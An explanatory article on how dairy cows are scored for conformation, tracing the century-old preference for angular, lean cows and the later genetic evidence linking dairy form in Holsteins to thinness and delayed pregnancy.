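# Judging dairy cows for angularity, and its genetic link to thin, less fertile Holsteins

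## How dairy cows are scored by eye, and how the scores are checked

Dairy cattle evaluation is the practice of judging cows on their build and appearance, which breeders call conformation or type, rather than on their milk records. Farmers, breed associations and show judges have used it for more than a century to choose breeding stock. For much of that time they favoured angularity, meaning a lean, sharp-boned look with open ribs, because such cows tended to give a lot of milk. Geneticists later found that in Holsteins, the black-and-white breed, this look is associated with thinness, slower return to pregnancy and more disease, while its link to length of life is still disputed. It is harder to say how much of this the scoring caused, because breeders were also selecting for milk. AI developers run a similar risk when they train models on human ratings, because raters can reward how an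 answer looks.

### On the farm and in the show ring

Classifiers are trained employees of a breed association who visit farms and mark each cow against a written description of the ideal one. Maureen DeBruin, a classifier for Holstein Association USA, scores 17 individual features and gives marks for five sections of a scorecard. Late in 2022 she visited a farm in Winnebago, Illinois, to score about 180 cows in a registered herd of 400. The association had 16 classifiers at the time, each scoring about 2,000 cows a month, according to AgriNews' *A Year in the Life of a Farmer* (2022). DeBruin travels 20 days in 30, so at that rate she would score about 100 cows a day, with a few minutes for each.

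A classifier visits the Winnebago farm every seven months. One cow's score had risen from 78 to 85 since an earlier visit, and John Mitchell, one of the owners, said such a rise can add value to her daughter at a sale. Cows' scores are also added to their sires' files and contribute to the sires' genetic evaluations. Holly Brough of Shelburne Farms, in Vermont, watched a classifier score 22 Brown Swiss cows. The classifier praised one cow's udder, approved of a leg, remarked that she had grown up a lot and called out "88".

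A show judge ranks a class of animals of one breed and roughly one age, so one places first even if all of them are mediocre. A classifier instead scores each cow against the ideal, and could in principle give every cow on a farm the same score. Mississippi State University Extension (2024) teaches young judges to compare cow with cow and then defend the placing aloud, an exercise known as giving oral reasons. Judges still consider the ideal. Ted Halbach, who coached student judging teams at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote in *Learning linear evaluation* (2014) that a judge applies the scorecard of the Purebred Dairy Cattle Association, the umbrella body of the American breed associations, to each animal. But only the classifiers' scores are used in the genetic evaluation of bulls.

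### How the marks add up

In the American Holstein programme, the classifier marks each of the five sections from 1 to 100, based on how closely the cow matches the association's model of true type. The final score is the weighted sum of these marks. The weights below come from Holstein Association USA's *Linear Descriptive Traits*, and the marks are for an invented cow.

| Section | Weight | Mark | Contribution |
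|---|---|---|---|
| Front end and capacity | 15% | 84 | 12.6 |
| Dairy strength | 20% | 86 | 17.2 |
| Rump | 5% | 80 | 4.0 |
| Feet and legs | 20% | 82 | 16.4 |
| Udder | 40% | 88 | 35.2 |
| **Final score** | | | **85.4** |

This cow is graded "Very Good", which covers scores from 85 to 89. "Excellent" runs from 90 to 97, the top of the scale. The dairy strength section covers sharpness, width and strength. Five more points for dairy strength would raise her final score by one point, and five more for the udder would raise it by two.

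For linear traits, the classifier places one body feature on a scale between its two biological extremes, from 1 to 50 in US Holsteins and from 1 to 9 in many other countries. For rump width, 1 point stands for 2 inches, 25 points for 4½ inches and 50 points for 7 inches, so each point is about a tenth of an inch. The International Committee for Animal Recording (ICAR) publishes common rules for such schemes. Under its *Section 05*, a linear score records the degree of a trait, not its desirability. Section marks and final scores record desirability. On the scale for rump angle, for example, 50 means a steep slope from the hip bones (hooks) down to the pin bones at the rear, but the association's ideal is a slight slope, scored 25. If a breed association changes its ideal, old linear scores keep their meaning, unlike old final scores.

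### Dairy form

Dairy form is the US linear trait for openness of rib and general sharpness. Its scale runs from "extremely tight" to "extremely open", and unlike those for rump width, its scores don't correspond to measurements in inches. A cow scoring near 50 has wide gaps between her ribs, which are flat and slant towards the tail. Her withers, the ridge between the shoulder blades, are sharp, and her backbone stands out. Her neck is long and lean, her thighs curve inwards and her skin is thin and loose. A cow scoring near 1 has ribs set close together, and she usually looks rounder over the withers and thicker in the neck and thigh.

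There is some doubt about what classifiers score as dairy form. In his 2003 University of Tennessee doctoral dissertation, *Body Condition Score and Dairy Form as Indicators of Dairy Cattle Disease*, Chad Dechow defined it as the spacing between the ribs, but thought many classifiers probably judged the cow's overall angularity. Halbach explicitly taught it as a combination of ribs, thighs, neck, withers and skin.

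Outside the United States, the closest trait was called angularity until the World Holstein-Friesian Federation renamed it "rib structure" in 2022. ICAR followed in June 2023. Under the definition in ICAR's *05 Conformation recording Appendix 1* (2021), the classifier looks from behind at how far the ribs arch outwards, which counts for 60 per cent, and from the side at how far they point to the rear, which counts for 40 per cent. The definition states that "openness is not part of the definition", so the international trait now excludes the quality on which the American scale bases its labels.

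### Body condition

Body condition score (BCS) measures how much fat a cow carries. Farmers and vets often take it by hand. They feel the backbone and the short ribs, which form a bony shelf on either side of the loin, and give a score from 1 (emaciated) to 5 (fat). The Government of Alberta's *What's the Score* says that at a score of 1, the ends of the short ribs are sharp to the touch and the vertebrae stand out. With practice, scoring takes 10 to 15 seconds a cow, according to the Government of Ontario. Canada's code of practice for dairy cattle requires farmers to act when a cow scores 2.0 or less.

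Classifiers score body condition by eye, on the same scales as their linear traits. ICAR defines the trait as the covering of fat over the tail head and rump, and advises classifiers to look mainly at the loin for scores up to 6 and at the root of the tail for fatter cows. In the United States, body condition is a research trait. Classifiers record it, but it isn't a separate part of the final score, although the description of dairy strength includes a condition "appropriate for the stage of lactation".

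That qualification is there because a cow's body condition changes during lactation. After calving, she puts more energy into milk than she eats and burns body fat to cover the gap, a state known as negative energy balance. In Dechow's data on first-lactation Holsteins, average condition fell by about 3.4 points on the 50-point scale by day 69 after calving and recovered most of that loss by about day 305. A classifier who visits in the third month after calving therefore sees a thinner cow than one who visits in the ninth.

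Visible fat affects the scores for both dairy form and body condition. Fat fills the hollows between the ribs, rounds the withers and thickens the thigh, so a cow who loses it looks sharper without any change in her skeleton. Feeding does not change the arch, slant or spacing of the ribs, so a cow can in principle have wide, well-sprung ribs under a good covering of fat. But the classifier judges the whole animal in a few minutes, and in American Holsteins the two scores have a strong negative correlation.

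### What a bull passes on

Breeders care about the scores because the traits are partly inherited. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences. Dechow estimated it at 0.37 for stature, 0.24 for dairy form and 0.22 for body condition. For stature, this means inherited differences account for a little over a third of the variation in height that remains among these Holsteins after adjusting for herd, age and stage of lactation. Feeding, illness, chance and classifier error account for the rest.

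The genetic correlation between two traits is the degree to which their inherited parts vary together, from −1 to +1. It can have the opposite sign to the correlation a farmer sees in the barn. In Dechow's work on herd records of body condition, first-lactation cows that were fatter at calving lost more condition in the following weeks. That correlation was about 0.55, partly because the loss is calculated from the starting score. The genetic correlation was between −0.15 and −0.26. Cows with an inherited tendency to be fat at calving lost less condition, whereas cows that were fat because of how the farmer had fed them lost more.

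Genetic evaluations turn such figures into predictions for individual animals. The usual unit is the predicted transmitting ability (PTA). *Individual Traits*, a glossary from the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), defines it as the expected difference in an animal's offspring when the other parent is average. If a bull has a PTA of +1 for daughter pregnancy rate, one more in every hundred of his non-pregnant daughters should conceive in each 21-day period than in the breed's base population. A parent passes on half its genes, so an animal's PTA is half its estimated breeding value. The PTA for final score is abbreviated PTAT. Holstein linear traits are reported as standardized transmitting abilities (STAs), which share one scale, so a bull at +2 for stature is about as unusual as a bull at +2 for teat length.

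### Checking the classifiers

The scores are comparable only if all of a country's classifiers mean the same thing by "open" or "tall". ICAR wants classifiers to be full-time professionals with no commercial stake in the bulls whose daughters they score. Their working papers should not mention a cow's pedigree or performance, and they should change districts regularly so that one person's scoring habits are not mistaken for genetic differences between regions. At training sessions, a group scores the same cows and discusses the differences. Sometimes the group scores the cows again in the afternoon to check whether each member's scores match those from the morning. Head offices also monitor routine scores. On a scale of 1 to 9, a classifier's scores should average about 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.5. If nearly every score is a 5, the classifier is not distinguishing between cows.

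A harder test is whether classifiers who never see the same cows judge them in the same way. Artificial insemination allows this test because it spreads one bull's daughters over many herds. If the daughters one classifier sees look tall, those seen by other classifiers should look tall too. Veerkamp, Gerritsen, Koenen and colleagues (2002), in *Evaluation of classifiers that score linear type traits and body condition score*, compared 18 Dutch classifiers in this way, using 91,589 first-lactation cows by 601 bulls. They flagged a trait when a classifier's scores had a weak genetic correlation with everyone else's, or an unusual spread. Classifiers averaged 3.3 flags for weak correlations, with a range of 0 to 9. None of these flags were for body condition or stature. The worst traits were feet and legs, foot angle, the central ligament of the udder and, surprisingly for a trait that can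 be measured with a ruler, rump width. Each was flagged for between 6 and 12 of the 18 classifiers.

American classifiers had more trouble with body condition at first. They started scoring it in the autumn of 1997, and Dechow, reviewing the records up to mid-2000, discarded those of 11 of the 29 classifiers. Ten had given the same score to more than 30 per cent of their first-lactation cows. The eleventh's scores had a genetic correlation of only 0.75 with those of the rest, while the correlations for the other 17 he could test were all above 0.90. The heritability of body condition was 0.14 in the unedited records and 0.19 in the edited ones, as one would expect if uneven scoring had been hiding inherited differences.

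Holstein Association USA's *Genetic Evaluations for Production and Type in the USA* describes a model that corrects scores after the visit by comparing each cow with herdmates scored on the same day and adjusting for age and stage of lactation. ICAR wants classifiers to record only what they see and leave all such adjustment to the model. The American association's classifiers, however, do consider age and stage of lactation when they give section marks. The association also limits which scores count. A cow's records affect her relatives' evaluations only if she is first scored before 43 months of age. Under the rules in Holstein Association USA's *Classification*, the scores of optional cows, which the farmer may present or hold back, do not count at all. Otherwise a farmer could make a bull look better by presenting only the bull's best daughters.

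These checks measure how closely classifiers agree. Eighteen classifiers could rank cows identically on a trait that does not benefit the cows, and only records of health, fertility and survival would show this.

### Why breeders select on looks

Breeders would like to select directly for cows that conceive promptly and last for years, but both traits are slow to measure and weakly inherited. Nobody knows how long a cow will stay in the herd until she has left it. Dechow gives a heritability below 0.10 for productive life, the time that daughters stay in milk in the herd, and 0.04 for daughter pregnancy rate. A cow's appearance is recorded during her first lactation, when she is two or three years old, and is several times more heritable, so breeders use it as a proxy for fertility and longevity.

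How well this works depends on the genetic correlation between the two traits. Quantitative geneticists have a standard formula for the change to expect in one generation, the correlated response:

CR = i × h(x) × r(g) × σ(A,y)

Here x is the trait that the breeder selects on, and y is the trait that changes along with it.

- i is the selection intensity: how far the chosen parents exceed the average for x, in standard deviations.
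- h(x) is the square root of the heritability of x.
- r(g) is the genetic correlation between x and y.
- σ(A,y) is the genetic standard deviation of y, the typical size of inherited differences in y, in y's own units.

A breeder who selects for stature can use Dechow's estimates to predict the change in strength, the linear trait for width and sturdiness. The heritability of stature is 0.37, so its square root, h(x), is 0.61. The genetic correlation between the two traits is 0.73. The genetic variance of strength is 10.8, so its genetic standard deviation, σ(A,y), is 3.29 points. With a selection intensity of 1, which is about what results from breeding only from the tallest 38 per cent of both sexes, the response is 1 × 0.61 × 0.73 × 3.29, or about 1.5 points of strength per generation. Selecting on strength itself, with a heritability of 0.27, would gain 1.7 points, so the breeder gets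 most of the benefit without scoring strength. If the genetic correlation were −0.73, strength would fall by about 1.5 points per generation, and a breeder who never scored it would not notice the decline.

By the same arithmetic, with equal selection intensity and one record per cow, selecting on a visual trait (x) improves fertility (y) faster than selecting on fertility itself whenever h(x) × r(g) is larger than h(y). For a pregnancy rate with a heritability of 0.04, h(y) is 0.2. For a body trait with a heritability of 0.25, h(x) is 0.5. Selecting on that body trait would therefore improve fertility faster if its genetic correlation with pregnancy rate were above 0.4.

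Scoring by eye has been most successful for udders. Earlier studies that Dechow cites found less clinical mastitis in cows with an inherited tendency to shallow, firmly attached udders, and a classifier can see both traits in a first-lactation cow. Mississippi State University Extension claims more broadly that "functional type", which covers udder support, feet and legs, and body size, is linked to longer herd life.

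The advantage shrinks as a bull gets older, because records from enough daughters make up for a low heritability. For an example Holstein bull, USDA (2025), the US Department of Agriculture, lists reliabilities, which measure how far each prediction can be trusted, of 93 to 95 per cent for his composites of body traits, 79 per cent for daughter pregnancy rate and 74 per cent for livability, the likelihood that his daughters do not die on the farm. Breeders benefit only if such predictions are published. CDCB dates American evaluations of linear type traits to 1978, productive life to 1994, daughter pregnancy rate to 2003 and livability to 2016, so for 25 years American breeders could look up the build of a bull's daughters but not how readily they conceived.

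## The scorecards and show rings that rewarded a sharp cow

American type evaluations began in 1978, but the ideal behind them was close to a century old. By the early 1890s, advisers to dairy farmers were recommending lean, angular cows. In 1994, all the American dairy breeds shared a scorecard that gave a fifth of its marks for much the same look.

### Dairy temperament

"Dairy temperament" was an older name for what later scorecards call dairy character. Washburn (1919), in *Productive Dairying*, a textbook for agricultural schools, described a cow with this temperament as alert and almost nervous, with a thin neck, fairly sharp withers, lean shoulders, a prominent spine and thin thighs. Temperament was one part of "dairy type", which also required a well-developed udder and a middle large enough to hold plenty of feed. Breeders had earlier summed up a good cow's outline as a triple wedge.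 Her body was deeper toward the udder than at the nose, wider at the back than at the front when seen from above, and wider at the floor of the chest than at the sharp tops of the shoulders when seen from the front.

The argument for leanness was that surplus flesh wasted feed. A cow has to maintain her own body before she has anything left for milk. Washburn compared surplus flesh to an oversized house. A farmer who spends $4,000 on a house when a $3,000 one would do has wasted $1,000, and must then keep the unused rooms in repair. Similarly, a cow uses feed to put on unneeded flesh, then uses more every day to maintain it.

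Washburn also said the question of whether such a lean cow could withstand hardship came up continually. He thought she could, and that she might well have the stronger constitution, because he believed fat squeezed the small blood vessels and made the heart work harder. He offered no records of illness or lifespan to support this. He warned that breeders could go too far and produce a cow "too excitable and too tender to withstand ordinary conditions", but he didn't say how thin that would be.

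### The Minnesota comparisons

Some breeders rejected the whole idea. J. McLain Smith, who bred Red Polls, a breed kept for both milk and beef, collected the results of public milking tests held in seven states in the autumn of 1892, leaving out heifers and cows late in lactation. Over 24 hours, five Red Polls averaged 1.57 pounds of butterfat, sixteen Holsteins 1.45 pounds and fifteen Jerseys 1.27 pounds. Houghton's 1897 breed history, *Holstein-Friesian Cattle*, reprinted these figures along with Smith's opinion that the experiment stations' advice to avoid any tendency to beef was "pure 'rot'". The best dairy cow Smith had ever seen, a Brown Swiss called Brienz, looked nothing like the dairy type.

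Five cows are a small sample, and Smith had an interest in the result. He admitted that the Red Polls also had the advantage of being milked at home. More fundamentally, he compared yields, whereas the case for the dairy type was about cost. Washburn accepted that some fleshy cows gave a great deal of milk, but said nobody had shown that they gave it as cheaply.

In *Dairy herd record for 1893*, T. L. Haecker of the University of Minnesota reported the cost of producing butter over a winter. He grouped the cows by build, from blocky animals, through slender ones of beef and dairy type, to deep-bodied, angular ones. The beefy cows used the most feed per pound of butter and the dairy type used the least.

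Washburn gives figures from further comparisons that the Minnesota station published in 1900. Each group had five to ten cows. The accounts valued feed at farm prices and counted only butterfat as income, on the assumption that the skim milk, manure and calf would pay for the labour. Net receipts in the table are the butterfat income per cow minus the cost of her feed.

| Comparison | Feed, dairy type | Feed, other cows | Net receipts, dairy type | Net receipts, other cows |
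|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.82 | $28.21 | $46.95 | $26.19 |
| 2 | $15.14 | $13.86 | $26.41 | $14.17 |
| 3 | $37.60 | $30.64 | $38.11 | $20.37 |
| 4 | $23.35 | $22.11 | $56.91 | $26.72 |

The dairy-type cows returned 79 to 113 per cent more than the others after feed costs. They ate 6 to 23 per cent more in every comparison, but their butter sales were higher by a much larger margin. This fits the idea that their feed went to the udder rather than to fat. Washburn also cites Haecker's estimate that a cow converts 29 per cent of her digestible feed into milk, while a steer converts barely 14 per cent into edible flesh.

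These differences are large, but they can't be credited to leanness alone. The dairy type also had bigger middles and better udders, and with so few cows in each group, breed or age could explain part of the gap. The accounts cover only butter and feed for one winter, so they don't record whether a cow got back in calf or how many more winters she lasted.

### Judging without milk records

Few farmers could weigh feed and milk for months as the Minnesota station did. In the nineteenth century, the usual alternative was a butter test, in which the owner churned the milk a cow gave over a set period, typically seven days, and weighed the butter. According to USJersey's *Historical Review*, the first systematic collection of Jersey tests, published in 1882, relied on owners' private records without impartial evidence to support them.

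A week's yield also depended heavily on how the owner fed the cow. Houghton reports that Cromwell Maid, a Jersey of about 900 pounds, made 29 pounds 12 ounces of butter in a seven-day test in July 1887 while eating nearly 35 pounds of grain and meal a day. Official tests were more reliable but cost more, since an inspector had to attend every milking for a week and the owner paid the travelling expenses. By March 1897 the Holstein association's Advanced Registry, a list reserved for superior animals, held 843 seven-day butter records, of which disinterested officials had supervised only 151.

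In the 1930s, appearance was still a serious alternative to production records for deciding which cows to keep. Petersen and Searles (1936) gave farmers both options in *Judging Dairy Cattle*, a University of Minnesota bulletin. Farmers could use records of milk and fat, or "appearance and type". The bulletin noted that many owners kept unprofitable cows for years because they did not know they were losing money. The animal on its cover, Langwater Waldorf, had gone unbeaten at the shows of 1931–32.

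The judges' case was a good one for a farmer without records. If a healthy cow in full milk eats heartily and stays lean, her feed is probably going into milk. If she puts on fat, some of the feed is going there instead. Looking at a cow takes a minute and costs nothing, while a week's official test required an inspector. The judges were also right about the direction of the link, since geneticists later found that Holsteins with an inherited tendency to sharpness tend to give more milk.

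Breeders had trusted other visible signs that turned out to be worthless. The best known was the escutcheon, the area above the udder where the hair grows upwards. Before 1837 a Frenchman, François Guénon, sorted escutcheons into 64 kinds and assigned each a yearly milk yield. The French government gave him a pension, and almost all the breed associations adopted the escutcheon as a point of merit. One forerunner of the American Holstein association, founded in 1879, based a registry on it, and three years later also required milk or butter records. In 1910 Charles Moran, a student at the University of Vermont, compared Guénon's predictions with a year of milk records from 100 cows in three herds and found no consistent agreement. Even so, Washburn found the escutcheon still on most scorecards.

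Comparing the escutcheon with milk records could reveal that it had no real connection with yield. The same check would have confirmed the value of leanness, which was connected with yield. The harm from leanness could show up only in health and fertility records, which nobody was comparing with the scorecards.

Holstein breeders considered production as well as looks. Solomon Hoxie, who devised the Advanced Registry, tried judging structure by itself and decided that it was not enough. When the registry opened in 1886, a cow had to score at least 75 per cent on a scale of points for build, weigh 1,000 pounds at full age and have a satisfactory milk or butter record. In the 1890s, after breeders' profits fell and official inspections became too expensive for them, the association made the inspection of build optional and accepted cows on sworn production records. Its ideal was also not sharp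 in every part. The scale for bulls that Houghton prints called for shoulders of medium thickness, "smoothly rounded at top".

### From "true type" to the 1994 scorecard

In the 1920s the Holstein association adopted painted and sculpted models of a "true type" cow and bull as its official ideal. It started classifying herds in 1929. In 1943 the Purebred Dairy Cattle Association introduced its Unified Scorecard, a single set of points for all the dairy breeds, and revised it in 1957, 1971, 1982 and 1994.

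Harbaugh (2007), in *Judging Guide*, a manual for beginners from the farm magazine *Hoard's Dairyman*, reprints the 1994 version. The udder is worth 40 points, dairy character 20, frame 15, feet and legs 15, and body capacity 10. Dairy character is there as "physical evidence of milking ability", and its main elements are openness, angularity, strength, flat bone and freedom from coarseness. The wording is close to Washburn's of some 75 years earlier. (The chine is the backbone just behind the withers.)

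| Part | Washburn's dairy type | 1994 scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Neck | Thin; muscular but not thick | "long, lean, and blending smoothly into shoulders" |
| Withers | Fairly sharp | "sharp with the chine prominent" |
| Ribs | Not among the marks of temperament | Wide apart, flat and deep, slanting towards the rear |
| Thighs | Thin, straight or curving inwards | "lean, in-curving to flat, and wide apart from the rear" |

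The 1994 card lists the parts in order of priority: ribs, thighs, withers, neck and skin. Most of the parts other than the ribs come closer to the ideal when a cow loses flesh. But a narrow, shallow-bodied cow lost marks for body capacity, strength was itself an element of dairy character, and judges were supposed to allow for the stage of lactation. The card had no heading for body condition, however.

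By 1994 breeders could consult milk records and genetic evaluations for yield, so they no longer needed to guess a cow's yield from her shape. A breeder who selected for both yield and dairy character was counting milk twice, and dairy character partly reflected thinness.

Teaching materials for young judges emphasized fat more than the card did. Mississippi State University Extension's *Judging Dairy Cattle*, a guide for the 4-H youth clubs, says the withers should be sharp with "no evidence of fat there", and the topline and rump should show none either. Harbaugh calls extra flesh on the thighs "a good clue" that a cow lacks dairy character. Harbaugh tells judges to expect some weight gain towards the end of lactation, but adds that a cow with true dairy quality will "milk this weight off in the early part of her next lactation", which treats negative energy balance as a mark of quality.

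The language of judging also pushed towards extremes. Mississippi State University Extension recommends that contestants use comparative words ending in "-er" in their oral reasons. Its suggested phrases for dairy character include "longer and leaner in the neck" and "sharper at the point of withers". Its nine stock criticisms under that heading describe cows that are thick, fleshy, coarse, plain or tight in the rib, and none describes a cow that is too thin. The closest is "narrow, weak, and frail", which is listed under body capacity. The suggested wording is "more correct" for rump angle and the set of the hind legs, where the best cow is somewhere in the middle. Dairy character has no such phrase, so a contestant who sticks to the list cannot say that a cow is already sharp enough.

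### How much sharpness affected the final score

Dairy character had a fifth of the points, but if all cows received similar marks for it, it would hardly change their ranking. Dechow's correlations are a better guide to its influence than its share of the points. They come from 207,149 American Holsteins aged 20 to 60 months, scored between October 1997 and June 2000, while the 1994 card was in force.

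| Trait | Genetic correlation with final score | Correlation between the scores themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Stature | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Strength | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Dairy form | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Body condition | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Of these four traits, dairy form had scores that correlated most strongly with final score, at 0.41. Differences in dairy form were therefore associated with about 17 per cent (0.41 squared) of the variation in final score. Stature and strength had closer genetic links to final score than dairy form did.

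Body condition was almost unrelated to final score, even though it has a genetic correlation of −0.72 with dairy form. This is probably because classifiers rewarded strength as well as dairy form. Strength has a genetic correlation of 0.69 with body condition, so thin cows tended to lose the marks for weakness that they gained for sharpness.

The formula for correlated response shows what this would mean for breeding. Final score has a heritability of 0.25 in these data, so h(x) is 0.5. The genetic standard deviation is 3.19 points for dairy form and 2.68 points for body condition, both on the 50-point scale. With a selection intensity of 1, the expected changes per generation are:

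- Selecting on final score changes dairy form by 0.5 × 0.34 × 3.19, or about +0.5 points.
- Selecting on final score changes body condition by 0.5 × 0.08 × 2.68, or about +0.1 points.
- Selecting on dairy form alone, with a heritability of 0.24, changes body condition by 0.49 × −0.72 × 2.68, or about −0.9 points.

Selecting only on final score would have made cows slightly sharper and left their condition roughly unchanged, while selecting only on dairy form would have made them thinner by almost a point each generation. This is evidence against the idea that classifiers made Holsteins thin simply by giving high final scores to thin cows. If the scoring did harm, it was more likely because breeders paid particular attention to dairy form, or selected on milk and sharpness together.

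The calculation applies to the late 1990s. Earlier revisions of the card may have rewarded other combinations of traits, and Dechow's figures do not cover them. A correlation near zero also does not mean that the final score kept cows from becoming thin. The score left out body condition, so breeders selecting for milk could make cows thinner without the score clearly showing it.

Dechow says that American breeders selected for higher dairy form because of its link with production. This describes their motive but doesn't establish how much weight they gave dairy form compared with milk itself.

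### From a score to a breeding decision

A high score influenced breeding partly because, as the Illinois farmer said, it could raise the price of a cow's offspring. Mississippi State University Extension says that the cows and bulls in high demand usually combine excellent milk production with good type, but that the dollar value of type is hard to determine. The Missouri Agricultural Experiment Station, which supervised official milk tests in its state, told breeders that a good production record greatly increased an animal's value. Owners therefore had reason to want both a high score and a good record, and one cannot tell from the price of a cow with both how much the buyer paid for her looks.

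A cow's final score also changed little over time. Its repeatability (how closely a cow's repeated scores agree) was 0.85 in Dechow's data, compared with 0.61 for dairy form and 0.33 for body condition. Under the Holstein association's rules, a final score could not fall after a cow was 60 months old. A seller could keep quoting a cow's best score even as her body condition rose and fell with each lactation.

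Looks mattered especially for bulls, because a bull gives no milk. Before genetic evaluations, a buyer had to judge him on his own build, his dam's record and any daughters he already had. To enter the Advanced Registry, a bull needed at least 80 per cent on the scale for structure, and an inspector also had to examine three of his offspring. Washburn's illustrations mostly present bulls as show champions or good examples of their breed, while several of the cows are world champions in butter production.

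A show win could therefore affect far more animals than the winner. Her owner could sell her sons as breeding bulls, and after artificial insemination became common, one son could have thousands of daughters in herds that were never shown. Semen companies could advertise a bull on his dam's score or show record and, once genetic evaluations for type existed, on his PTAT, the prediction for his daughters' final scores. By using these bulls, farmers who cared only about milk could end up with cows bred to the preferences of people who showed cattle.

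The effect of the shows themselves is much harder to measure. Geneticists can compare classification scores with cows' later records, but placings from different shows have no common scale. Exhibitors can also change how an animal looks. Harbaugh mentions "pulling throat" on a heifer, which makes her throat and neck look less fleshy. No study seems to have compared show placings with cows' later production or survival. There is therefore less evidence on shows than on classification, and it comes mainly from the scorecard and from what coaches taught young judges to reward.

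## American Holsteins: dairy form, thinness and delayed pregnancy

Geneticists had good reason to compare classification scores with breeding records, because American Holsteins were taking longer to get back in calf. The usual measure is days open, the number of days from calving to the next conception. According to CDCB's *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs* (2014), days open in Holsteins rose by 37 between 1960 and 2000. Breeders selected for milk throughout those 40 years, and many also selected for angularity, so the rise alone doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

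### Scores and pregnancies in 159,700 cows

Dechow, Rogers and colleagues (2004), in *Body Condition Scores and Dairy Form Evaluations as Indicators of Days Open*, tried to separate them. Two of the five researchers worked for Holstein Association USA, which helped to pay for the study, and a third worked for the US Department of Agriculture. The team merged the classifiers' scores from October 1997 to June 2000 with records of milk yield and days open up to the end of 2002. This left 159,700 cows by 1,165 bulls, and 72 per cent of the cows were in their first lactation. The team counted any figure above 250 days open as 250, as the national evaluations did.

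The team estimated a genetic correlation by comparing groups of half-sisters. If some bulls' daughters are sharper than the cows around them and also conceive later, the pattern probably comes from the genes the bulls passed on. The team compared each cow's scores only with those of cows scored on the same visit, and her days open only with those of cows that calved in the same herd, year and season. They also adjusted dairy form and body condition for the stage of lactation.

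They used only one score per cow, but bulls that sire angular young cows nearly always sire angular older ones. A companion paper from the same group, *Heritability and correlations for body condition score and dairy form* (2004), found a genetic correlation of 0.94 between scores at 30 and 50 months, for both traits.

The table gives the main results. The right-hand column shows the phenotypic correlation, which is the correlation between the cows' records themselves.

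| Pair of traits | Genetic correlation | Phenotypic correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dairy form and body condition | −0.73 | −0.45 |
| Dairy form and milk yield | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Dairy form and days open | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Milk yield and days open | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Body condition and days open | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| Body condition and milk yield | −0.25 | −0.17 |

The genetic correlations have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.06, so none is likely to be due to chance. Cows with an inherited tendency to sharpness were thinner, gave more milk and took longer to conceive. Days open had a closer genetic link with dairy form than with milk yield.

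Canadian geneticists Dadati, Kennedy and Burnside had found much the same thing 18 years earlier, in a 1986 study cited by Dechow and colleagues. They studied Holsteins classified between 1976 and 1983, using calving interval, the time from one calving to the next, which is days open plus the length of a pregnancy. Calving interval had a genetic correlation of 0.43 with a trait called dairyness and 0.38 with dairy character. The American breed associations issued the 1994 scorecard eight years after these results were published.

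British data show a similar genetic link between angularity and slow breeding, but differ from the American data on milk yield. *The genetic relationship between calving interval, body condition score and linear type* (Pryce, 2000) used the scores of 44,672 first-lactation cows and 19,042 calving intervals. The genetic correlation between angularity and calving interval was 0.47, almost the same as the American figure for dairy form and days open. Milk, fat and protein yields had higher genetic correlations with calving interval, at 0.56 to 0.61, so in Britain yield was a better guide to slow breeding than angularity was.

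Culling could distort all these estimates. Cows sold for low yield are probably fleshier than average and might have conceived promptly, but those sold early enough have no fertility record. Their absence from the data would tend to make the link between sharpness and delayed pregnancy look weaker than it is. Dechow thought the effect was small, because American farmers were culling fewer cows for low yield than they had ten years before.

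### Why a farmer would hardly see it

The genetic correlation between dairy form and days open is 0.48, yet the correlation in the records is only 0.09. The two figures are compatible because a phenotypic correlation has an inherited part and an environmental part:

r(P) = h(x) × h(y) × r(g) + e(x) × e(y) × r(e)

Here h and r(g) mean the same as in the formula for correlated response, and r(e) is the correlation between the non-inherited influences on the two traits. Each e is the square root of one minus the heritability. In these data, heritability is 0.25 for dairy form and 0.04 for days open, so the inherited part is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.48, or about 0.05. Even a perfect genetic correlation would contribute only 0.10. Days open depends so much on feeding, illness, luck and the farmer's decisions that inherited differences barely show in any one cow.

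A correlation of 0.09 means that differences in dairy form account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in days open. In a herd of 100 cows, the correlation would be zero or negative by chance about one time in five. A farmer would need to check records on roughly 500 cows to be reasonably sure that the link existed.

The benefit of sharpness is much easier to see. Dairy form and milk yield have a phenotypic correlation of 0.42, so one accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in the other. Farmers' experience therefore supported the judges' preference for sharp cows.

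Selection still acts on the hidden link, because a breeder chooses bulls, and each bull's daughters average out the luck of individual cows. Dechow and colleagues used a standard formula for how reliable a bull's evaluation becomes as daughters accumulate:

reliability = n / (n + k), where k = (4 − h²) / h²

In this formula, n is the number of daughters and h² is the heritability. For days open k is 99, and for dairy form it is 15. With ten daughters, the reliability is 0.09 for days open and 0.40 for dairy form. The reliability of predicting days open from dairy form is 0.40 times the square of the genetic correlation, 0.48², which is also 0.09. So with ten daughters, dairy form predicts the fertility of a bull's daughters as well as their days open do, and with fewer than ten it predicts it better. With 200 daughters, days open is a much better predictor, with a reliability of 0.67 against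 0.21 for dairy form.

The team also studied 19 leading bulls that had just received their first full evaluations. These bulls averaged 55 daughters with dairy form scores but only 27 with fertility records. Adding dairy form raised the average reliability of their fertility evaluations from 0.44 to about 0.50. High dairy form was therefore an early sign of poor fertility, but it improved a cow's score on the scorecard.

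### From calving to the next pregnancy

The likely explanation is the negative energy balance that follows calving. While a cow is still burning body fat to make milk, she has to start ovulating again, show heat so the farmer knows when to inseminate her, conceive, and stay pregnant. A delay at any of these steps adds to her days open.

The energy shortage seems to delay the early steps toward pregnancy most. In research that Dechow and colleagues review, Butler and colleagues found in 1981 that cows ovulated on average ten days after their greatest energy deficit. A cow that takes longer to reach that point should therefore ovulate later. In 1990 Harrison and colleagues found that cows bred for high yield had larger deficits than cows of average merit. Both groups first ovulated at about the same stage, but farm staff did not see the high-yield cows in heat until day 66 on average, against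 day 43 for the others. A cow can ovulate without showing heat, so a farmer who relies on watching for it can lose about three weeks of breeding time.

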